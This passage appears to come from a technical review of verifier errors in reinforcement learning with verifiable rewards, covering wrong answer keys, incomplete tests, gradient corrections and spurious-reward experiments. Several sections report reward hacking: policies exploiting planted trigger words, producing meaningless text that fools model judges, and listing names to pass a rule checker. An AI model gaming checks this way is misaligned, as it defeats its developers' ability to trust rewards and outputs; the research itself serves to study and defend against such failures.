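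Huang and colleagues found that such natural errors lowered a model's benchmark scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, using either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid checker in which a small language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, and more training did not close the gap. Unlike the planted marker rule, the natural errors affected many kinds of answer, so no single change of format could avoid them all.

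### Occasional use of a perfect checker

Developers might be able to use an accurate checker for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating their faulty checkers with a perfect one. When a faulty checker had made learning plateau, using the perfect one every 10 steps was mostly enough to make learning slower instead. Preventing the collapse in their test required the perfect checker every second step, and using it less often slowed the collapse only slightly.

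In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the false-positive rate still rose to 100 percent. The faulty checker then had no further effect because it gave every response the same reward, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. A plateau is therefore much easier to repair than a collapse. "Certainly" goes easily with correct working, but the code-like text that came with "python" replaced the working.

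### From planted triggers to model judges

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32B version of OLMo trained for 250 steps. But all these runs used the same kind of arithmetic and the same planted flaws. They show that exploitable errors can cause plateaus and collapses, but they don't show how often real checkers contain such errors. A developer also can't easily use conditional advantage as a warning, because calculating it requires a perfect checker, which the developer lacks.

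Real checkers may also have several flaws at once, and the combined effect is hard to predict. In one trial, Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, and the checker rejected any response to which both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which stopped it from writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same checker.

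*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setting closer to practice, in which a language model scores open-ended responses against a list of criteria. The researchers planted known biases in the judge, such as a preference for responses that praise themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit the biases that were less closely tied to the task. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that would ruin a longer run.

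Huang and colleagues observed the same kind of failure without planting any bias. They fine-tuned a 1.5B reasoning model to judge answers, using about 20,000 examples in which the model's verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of responses that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. They then used the fine-tuned model as the second stage of the hybrid checker. At each checkpoint, they estimated the oracle reward by having GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions.

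For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward and GPT-4o's estimate stayed close. The training reward then jumped while the estimate fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character or long, meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The two rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and about step 200 on the general science set, WebInstruct-Verified. The model trained on the science set scored 35.9 percent on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, compared with 36.4 percent before training and 41.4 percent after training with rules alone.

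GPT-4o also makes errors as an oracle. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which it accepted content-free responses 14.6 percent of the time on average. If it accepted some of the policy's meaningless text, the true reward fell further than estimated.

The model before fine-tuning was a less accurate judge but showed no such failure during training. However, Huang and colleagues found several kinds of deliberately misleading responses that it accepted more than 20 percent of the time. They suggest that their policy was too weak to find these responses during training.

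Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. On Skywork-OR1, a different fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, gave a result of 60.6, compared with 58.7 for rules alone and 55.5 for the judge that failed. Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the oracle estimate throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this type, partly because a misleading response has more to influence when the judge writes out its reasoning. This is plausible, but it rests on one training run with one such judge.

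A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses of a 7B model. By the end, the 7B model produced generic text with no content instead of answering the questions. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment on MATH in which 5 of 10 runs with a model judge collapsed. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a known flaw in the checker does not determine whether a run will collapse.

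Even a simple search can find a flaw in a checker. Ray searched a fixed set of answer templates, without a language model, to maximise the reward from a faulty mathematics checker. The search reached an average reward of 0.967, but only 15.4 percent of its answers were correct by a stricter checker. The set already included templates that exploited the flaw, so the search only had to repeat the ones that earned high rewards.

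### A deterministic checker that tests the wrong property

Rule-based verifiers can also have false positives that models can exploit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker only tested whether the model's answer gave every listed train the right label, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

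The checker judged the labels correctly, so accepting a list is a false positive only because the task asked for a rule. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues ran the same answer on a copy of the task with the trains renamed. The rule about red cars still works there, but a list of the old names does not.

Two copies of a 7B OLMo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps each, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the stricter test. In the run with the original checker, scores on both rose together until about step 250. The checker's score then kept rising while the stricter test's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter test, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the original checker caused the shortcut, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

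Listing names replaces finding a rule, much as fake code replaced arithmetic, but the result was a plateau rather than a collapse. This may be because the model used lists mainly on problems it couldn't solve. Helff and colleagues found this pattern when they tested finished models on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Together, the models took the shortcut 458 times in the ten harder levels and 40 times in the ten easier ones. GPT-5 nano took it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort.

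Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the other models in their comparison took any. That comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models also took no shortcuts, even though they were trained with RLVR. The 32B OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 are a closer comparison, because they had the same training setup but OLMo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 took no shortcuts and OLMo 3.1 took 13.

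## Wrong answer keys and incomplete test suites

Some verifier errors come from the question's stored answer or tests. If the stored answer is wrong, the checker rewards that answer and rejects the right one every time. If a programming task has too few tests, the checker keeps accepting the same buggy programs. Unlike independent random errors, these errors don't cancel out as the model writes more responses to the question.

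### What a wrong key rewards

In the earlier fraction problem, the correct numerator is 14, but a mistake in multiplying out the brackets gives 7. Suppose that two of eight responses end in 14, three end in 7, and the rest each end in a different number. The table shows each answer's advantage under four checkers. The last checker accepts both 14 and 7, much as an incomplete test suite accepts both correct programs and programs with a common bug.

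| Accepted answer | Advantage of 14 | Advantage of 7 | Advantage of the others | J on this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct key) | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1 |
| 5,000 (wrong key that no response matches) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (wrong key that matches a common mistake) | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.5 |
| 14 or 7 (lenient checker) | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.5 |

With a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct response, so J on that question cannot be positive. If no response matches the key, the model learns nothing from the question. If the key matches a common mistake, training makes the mistake more probable and the correct answer less probable. The lenient checker also reinforces the mistake, but it reinforces the correct answer equally.

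Updates from other questions can outweigh a wrong key, because all questions share the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong keys therefore matter mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction. Randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the correct labels preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it.

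### How common wrong keys are

The highest measured error rate comes from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into SQL database queries. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 BIRD training examples and corrected 372 (62 percent). A separate review by Arcwise corrected 161 of 498 examples in BIRD's evaluation set (32 percent). This kind of data is unusually hard to label because an English question about a database often has several readings.

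Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions and in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K. The PRM800K labels mark individual reasoning steps, so that figure is weak evidence about errors in final answers. Neither figure gives the error rate for the mathematics sets that most RLVR experiments use.

Datasets can also inherit wrong keys from one another. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced more than 99.7 percent of 1.45 million training items to 20 original sources. A wrong key in one source could therefore appear in many datasets, although the tracing does not show how often this happens.

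The share of wrong rewards can be much smaller than the share of wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's own most common answer to each question as the key. At the start, only 37 percent of the keys were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Most wrong responses did not match the wrong key, so the checker still rejected them.

### Keys that the model can match

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems to compare wrong keys that the model could match with ones that it could not. The matched keys were wrong answers taken from the model's own responses during training, and the unmatched keys were strings that the model was unlikely to write. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general knowledge.

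| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, unmatched | Mathematics, matched | Other tests, unmatched | Other tests, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Matched keys did more harm at every level, and at 90 percent they left the model worse than before training. But between 30 and 70 percent, the difference in mathematics was less than 2 points. Matched keys are also harsher than real wrong keys, which stay fixed and may not match anything the model currently writes.

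When half the answer keys were wrong, accuracy on the questions with wrong keys at first rose almost as fast as accuracy on the others, but later fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared parameters.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang tested wrong keys in mathematics using a dataset that other researchers had built from DeepScaleR problems. Each key was supposed to be a wrong answer written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were going to train. But when they examined 20 of these keys, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key gave only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

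To remove correct answers from the supposedly wrong keys, they asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the keys with these lists, first with Math-Verify and then with GPT-5 as a judge, and so discarded 16.4 percent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of the final judgements by hand and found no errors, so few correct keys are likely to remain.

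The model was then trained with GRPO for three passes through the problems. Compared with training on correct keys, it scored an average of 1.5 points lower across the benchmarks when 10 percent of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With half the keys wrong, it scored about 3 points lower on MATH-500, and none of five modified algorithms reliably recovered the loss. With every key wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC.

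Even when every key was wrong, the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one on a single attempt. The theory of random errors predicts a collapse, because J is negative in this case. But a response had to present its answer properly to match even a wrong key, so the model could still learn the format. A model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box did as well or better, which suggests that formatting explains most of the improvement.

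When given more than one attempt per problem (pass@k), the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model, probably because training had made its already likely answers even more likely. Its average training reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because its own mistakes were easy to repeat. Its token choices became less varied, and its average response on AIME problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932.

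A developer who watched only the training reward would have preferred the run with wrong answer keys. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally can't detect the wrong responses a verifier accepts using only what they can observe during training. They need separate information about correctness, such as from an audit.

Zhu and Kang go too far in arguing that their results refute earlier claims that RLVR tolerates noise, including those of Lv and colleagues, because the two teams tested different errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a question, every wrong answer earned the same reward, so training did not favour one particular mistake. A model can tolerate many such reversals and still be harmed by answer keys that repeat its own errors.

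Zhu and Kang used the BIRD data to test the effect of errors made by people. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original 600 examples or the corrected ones. Models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples, so even large models were affected. Part of this loss may come from having less usable data, since only 228 of the original examples had correct keys. A third run on those 228 alone would have shown how much additional harm the wrong keys did.

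When Zhu and Kang trained models with random answers as keys, such as whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a milder version, with keys altered by small random amounts. Training still worked well with 60 percent of the keys wrong. With 90 percent wrong, which left about 120 correct keys, it worked less well than training on one correct example.

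Lucky matches may explain how arbitrary keys push a model below its starting point. If the keys never matched a response, training would waste computing time but could not make the model worse. A single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, so a series of them could strongly reinforce guessing. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Training on incomplete tests

Incomplete tests did far less damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Its author, Chuyifei Zhang, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with rewards from either the original tests, about three per task, or EvalPlus's extra tests, about 105 per task. Both rewards were tested with the same tasks, five random seeds and other settings. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points.

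After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang scored both groups on 292 new tasks with extra tests, and the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind. The 95 percent upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well within the limit. The extra reward was mostly due to easier tests, and there was no sign of better programming.

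About 15 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these apparent false positives under written rules and found that 47.57 percent were wrong, with an interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits or extra tests that rejected correct code. Wrong programs therefore received only about 7 percent of the rewards.

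The false positives did not become more common during training. In the main experiment, they made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run and 15.2 percent in the last. The same was true of runs twice as long, which used two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because that test had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

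The models already made the same kinds of mistake before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained models and could predict from them which tasks would later produce the most false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single faulty program.

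### Why wrong keys did more harm

Incomplete tests differ from wrong answer keys mainly in that they still reward correct programs. When a correct program and a buggy one both pass, they get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour either. It favours only buggy code when no correct program in the group passes. In Zhang's main experiment, this happened in 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, though some of the programs counted as buggy failed the extra tests without being wrong.

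The share of wrong keys also differed. The 9-point loss on MATH-500 came from a dataset with no correct keys. With 10 percent wrong keys, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points, which is much closer to Zhang's result.

Zhang's models also improved less from training, by under 3 points on new MBPP tasks and under 2 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, so errors had less improvement to reduce. A gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement, so the study does not rule out a substantial slowdown. The published counts imply that each training step used only 16 programs, compared with 1,024 responses per step in Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs.

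Wilson and colleagues' result suggests another reason. Zhang's false positives came from many different bugs, whose effects could partly cancel out. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys all came from the model they were training, so those keys may have reinforced the same habits on many questions. The shorter responses are consistent with this explanation, but no one has tested it directly.

A longer run could make incomplete tests more harmful. Zhang's Qwen models passed the original tests only about 60 percent of the time, so they could still learn much from those tests. Once a model passes nearly every time, the rewards within most groups are all equal, so training stops correcting the remaining bugs. A model trained on the extra tests could then keep improving. Doubling the training to 800 steps did not settle this, because Zhang reused the same 250 tasks and the models were still small.

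A larger model would reach that point sooner, and it might also find ways of passing the tests that a small model never tries. But it would probably write fewer buggy programs, so it's not clear whether incomplete tests would harm it more or less than a small model.

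## Correcting for verifier errors during training

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can adjust its rewards so that, on average, they equal those of a perfect checker. Cai et al. and *Noise-corrected GRPO* both adapt a formula for this from research on mislabelled data in supervised learning. Developers can also send rejected answers to a second checker, or fix errors in the answer keys and tests.

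### The backward correction

Random errors add the false-positive rate to the average reward and multiply the gap between correct and wrong responses by J. The backward correction reverses both:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{J}$$

With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.286$, and a reward of 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.143$. The checker accepts 80 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of wrong ones, so their average corrected rewards are

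$$0.8 \times 1.286 + 0.2 \times (-0.143) = 1, \qquad 0.1 \times 1.286 + 0.9 \times (-0.143) = 0$$

The formula can't show which rewards are mistaken. A correct response that the checker rejects now earns −0.143 instead of 0.

Dividing by J also increases the variance of the rewards. With error rates of 40 and 50 percent, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. A correct response earns each of these half the time. The average is still 1, but the variance is 25, compared with 0.33 at the lower error rates. Averaging out that much noise would take about 77 times as many responses.

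### Why ordinary GRPO cancels it

Subtracting the group's mean removes any shift in the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling. If the checker rewards two of eight responses, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619. Each rewarded response then has an advantage of $(1.286 - 0.214)/0.619 \approx 1.73$, the same as without the correction. Both teams therefore had to change the normalisation as well.

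*Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under a perfect checker. The method subtracts the variance that the checker's errors would produce from the variance of the corrected rewards. In the same group, this lowers the divisor from 0.619 to about 0.47 and scales the advantages up to 2.27 and −0.76. When the estimated variance is negative, which can happen in a small group, the software uses a small positive constant instead.

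For Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, the correction divides every advantage by J. If the developer uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty by the same factor. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these settings can absorb such a factor. The correction may still be useful, because the KL penalty makes random errors permanently lower final accuracy. But a developer could get the same effect by tuning the learning rate and KL penalty directly, without measuring the checker's errors.

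### The forward correction

The forward correction, which Cai and colleagues propose for heavier noise, needs only the false-negative rate. It doesn't estimate the true reward. Instead it multiplies each response's gradient by a weight, which is $\rho^-$ if the checker accepts the response and $\rho^- - 1$ if it rejects it. With 20 percent false negatives, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Their averages for correct and wrong responses are

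$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.7$$

On average, the update directly changes only the wrong responses, making them less probable. Because probabilities must sum to one, the correct responses gain the probability that the wrong ones lose. The method never divides by J, so the weights stay small however noisy the checker is.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random 10 percent of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, the small verifier model that Xu and colleagues trained. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and rejects 624. TinyV checks 62 of the rejections and overturns 10, which suggests about 100 false negatives in all. The estimated rate is $100/(100+400)$, or 20 percent. The software averages this figure over successive steps because the rate changes as the policy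 does. The estimate assumes that every response the rules accept is correct and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate will be too high.

However, the false-negative rate may not matter much. The two weights always differ by 1, so the rate only determines the constant the method subtracts from every reward. In theory, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient. Cai and colleagues concede this, but point out that the constant can matter in practice because of clipping and limited batches. When they had the method assume false-negative rates between 10 and 30 percent (the true rate was 20 percent), the scores hardly changed.

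The forward correction may help because it drops GRPO's normalisation rather than because it uses the checker's error rate. When a checker rejects all eight responses to a question, GRPO gives them zero weight, whereas the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.8. Comparing the method with an uncorrected run that subtracts an arbitrary constant from the reward would show how much the error rate contributes.

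### Results with artificial errors

Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections brought Qwen and Llama models close to the scores they reached with correct rewards when the verifier produced 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives. The corrections also protected other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, before training. Training with uncorrected noise reduced this to 43.9 percent, while the corrected models scored 73.8 and 74.2 percent.

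In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5 percent for ordinary answer formats and 45 percent for risky ones such as decimals, while the false-positive rate was 20 percent for all formats. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6 percent after training on the uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the theory of random errors the model should have improved even without correction. Its decline suggests that the corrections fixed some instability in training as well as the average size of the signal.

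*Noise-corrected GRPO* tested the backward correction on several small models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model and test | False positives, false negatives | Correct rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10, 20 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40, 50 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10, 20 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
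| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10, 20 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10, 20 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The correction helped in every row but usually recovered less than half of the loss. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, which scored over 5 points higher with the correction than with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Their theory doesn't predict this, since the correction can at best restore the clean signal on average. The result could also be due to chance.

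### Results with real checkers

To measure real error rates, *Noise-corrected GRPO* set aside 20 percent of the GSM8K training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, which gave 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. The sample needed for a given relative precision in J grows as $1/J^2$. By the paper's formula, estimating J to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,800 answers of each kind when J is 0.7, and about 88,000 when J is 0.1.

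The researchers then used reward models as checkers, turning their scores into accept or reject verdicts. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5 to 59.2 percent on GSM8K with AceMath-7B-RM as the checker. The other Dr. GRPO gains in mathematics were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs, the two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

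In some of the paper's GRPO runs, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary normalisation, which cancels the correction. These runs should have matched the uncorrected ones, yet with one reward model they scored 72.8 instead of 76.5. By the researchers' own algebra, the drop must come from chance or some detail of the software, though they took it as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. The full correction improved on uncorrected GRPO by less than 3 points with either reward model. Those gains are smaller than the drop, so they could also be due to chance.

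Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based checker. The table gives average pass@1 (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "appeals" column, TinyV's verdicts replaced some of the checker's rejections, but the gradient was not corrected.

| Model | Untrained | Rules alone | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
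| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than rules alone. On pass@8, it helped only two of the four models, and the other two did slightly worse than with rules alone. It added little overhead, with about 8,000 calls to TinyV in the run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

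Appeals without the correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four models. This is a poor test of appeals, because TinyV checked only a tenth of the rejections, so it could recover at most a tenth of the false negatives. It may also have accepted some wrong answers, because it judged them without the reference answer.

### A second opinion on every rejection

Xu and colleagues designed TinyV to recheck every answer that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a model's average score from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step take 6 percent longer. They also note that nobody has reported TinyV's own false-positive rate.

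Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker works the same way. It gained 2.3 points over Math-Verify alone but added 25.7 percent to the training time. Its second stage was a 1.5B reasoning model that writes out its thinking before each verdict, which probably explains much of the added time. On general science, where Math-Verify rejects about half of all correct answers, a hybrid with a different judge raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.4 to 45.0 percent.

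The second judge doesn't have to be very accurate. Among the DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify rejected, the 1.5B model accepted only half of the correct ones, and 30 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. On its own, the model accepted 77 percent of all correct answers, because small models can overthink easy cases. Running Math-Verify first avoided most of those mistakes, and the two stages together accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

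If verifier errors were random, adding the second judge should have made little difference. Math-Verify alone accepted 93.5 percent of the correct answers, and the hybrid also accepted more wrong ones. If half of all responses are correct, J rises only from about 0.93 to 0.95. The 2.3-point gain more likely came from questions on which Math-Verify rejected every correct response. The model could learn nothing from those questions until the second judge accepted some of its answers. A second judge is therefore most useful against systematic false negatives, which an average error rate can hide.

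### Why a more accurate checker may help little

The xVerify models are far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying a fixed set of responses. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved training by only 0.8 points.

A fixed test set can overstate the errors a verifier makes during training, because the policy adapts to its checker. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to box their answers because Math-Verify required it. Unboxed answers all count against Math-Verify on a fixed test set, but they become rare during training. There may also be few errors left to fix. Huang and colleagues found that xVerify-3B-Ia accepted 93.2 percent of correct DeepScaleR answers, almost the same share as Math-Verify.

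Their own training run gave a more favourable result. With xVerify-3B-Ia as the second stage of the hybrid, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 percent for rules alone. The difference is about two problems out of 30, and they reported no other benchmark for this run, so it is still unclear whether xVerify helps training much.

The judge's second opinion can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot remove false positives and may add new ones. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of whether a policy can exploit it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, misleading openings succeeded against general-verifier 22.1 percent of the time and against xVerify-3B-Ia 0.2 percent of the time.

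Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe fine-tuning a judge on phrases known to fool it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

### Matching the remedy to the error

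| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | Random errors at known rates | J near zero, exploitable false positives, wrong keys that match the model's mistakes |
| Forward correction | Random errors with a known false-negative rate | Exploitable false positives, wrong keys that match the model's mistakes |
| Second opinion on rejections | Correct answers in forms that the rules reject | Wrong keys, false positives from either checker |
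| Training a judge against known tricks | Exploitable false positives already discovered | Tricks that nobody has found yet |
| Repairing keys and tests | Wrong keys, missing or faulty tests | Items outside the audit, correct answers that the checker misreads |

Both gradient corrections assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Cai and colleagues show that when errors also depend on what the response contains, a bias remains, equal to the covariance between the checker's errors and the gradient. For example, if a checker rewards "Certainly", a correction based on a false-positive rate of 2 percent, measured before training, would still favour responses with that word. Updating the rate wouldn't help for long, because J approaches zero as the word spreads. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

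The corrections also fail when the answer key is wrong. In the earlier example, a key of 7 instead of 14 gave a J of −0.5 on that question. A correction that uses the average error rates for the whole dataset divides by a positive J, so it strengthens the update towards 7. Reversing the update would require the error rates for that question, and a developer who knew those could correct the key instead. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data, where the keys were the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

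Fixing a verifier can take little effort when a developer knows where its errors are. Zhang could predict before training which test suites would produce the most false positives, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the false positives. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

A dataset's answer key needs correcting only once, whereas having a judge recheck rejected answers adds computation to every training step. But a correct key doesn't help when the checker can't parse a correct answer, so many datasets need both. The key should be corrected first, because a judge that compares answers with a wrong key will again reject correct ones.

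## Experiments with random and incorrect rewards

All of these remedies assume that a model learns more from accurate rewards than from inaccurate ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a surprisingly small difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when they rewarded correct answers, and 21.4 points when they assigned every reward by a simulated coin toss.

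Much of the research on verifier errors uses Qwen models. If a model can improve without any information about correctness, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the verifier was accurate.

### The five rewards

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps, without a KL penalty. Each step used 64 problems and 16 responses to each. The software divided these 1,024 responses into eight batches and updated the model after each batch. The prompt was Qwen's own, which asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They compared five rewards:

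| Reward | A response earns 1 if |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the correct reference answer |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts |
| Format | it contains a box with something inside |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer that was wrong |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads |

The model generated the majority-vote labels before training, and they stayed fixed. For the incorrect-label reward, the researchers kept only the problems whose majority answer was wrong. That run therefore used a different, harder set of problems and is a less exact comparison than the others.

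The five rewards differ in how much they depend on the response. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, an incorrect-label reward still uses the verifier, a format reward inspects the response, and a random reward does neither. The random reward is a coin toss that accepts half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones, so its Youden's J is exactly 0. The incorrect-label reward rejects every correct response, so its J can't be positive.

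The format reward has a positive J at the start of training. With Qwen's prompt, 78.9 percent of the untrained model's responses on MATH-500 contained an answer that the software could extract, and 49.4 percent were correct. Responses without an extractable answer count as wrong, so a format reward would accept all the correct responses, along with 29.5 of the 50.6 percent that were wrong. This gives a false-positive rate of about 58 percent and a J of about 0.42. J falls to 0 once every response contains a boxed answer. Shao and colleagues accordingly class the format reward as weak and reserve "spurious" for the random and incorrect-label rewards, though they often group all three together in their summaries.

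### Gains in mathematics

The untrained model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500. The table shows how many points it gained with each reward.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports the same gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. In a separate run, training on a single problem with its correct answer produced a gain of 26.0 points.

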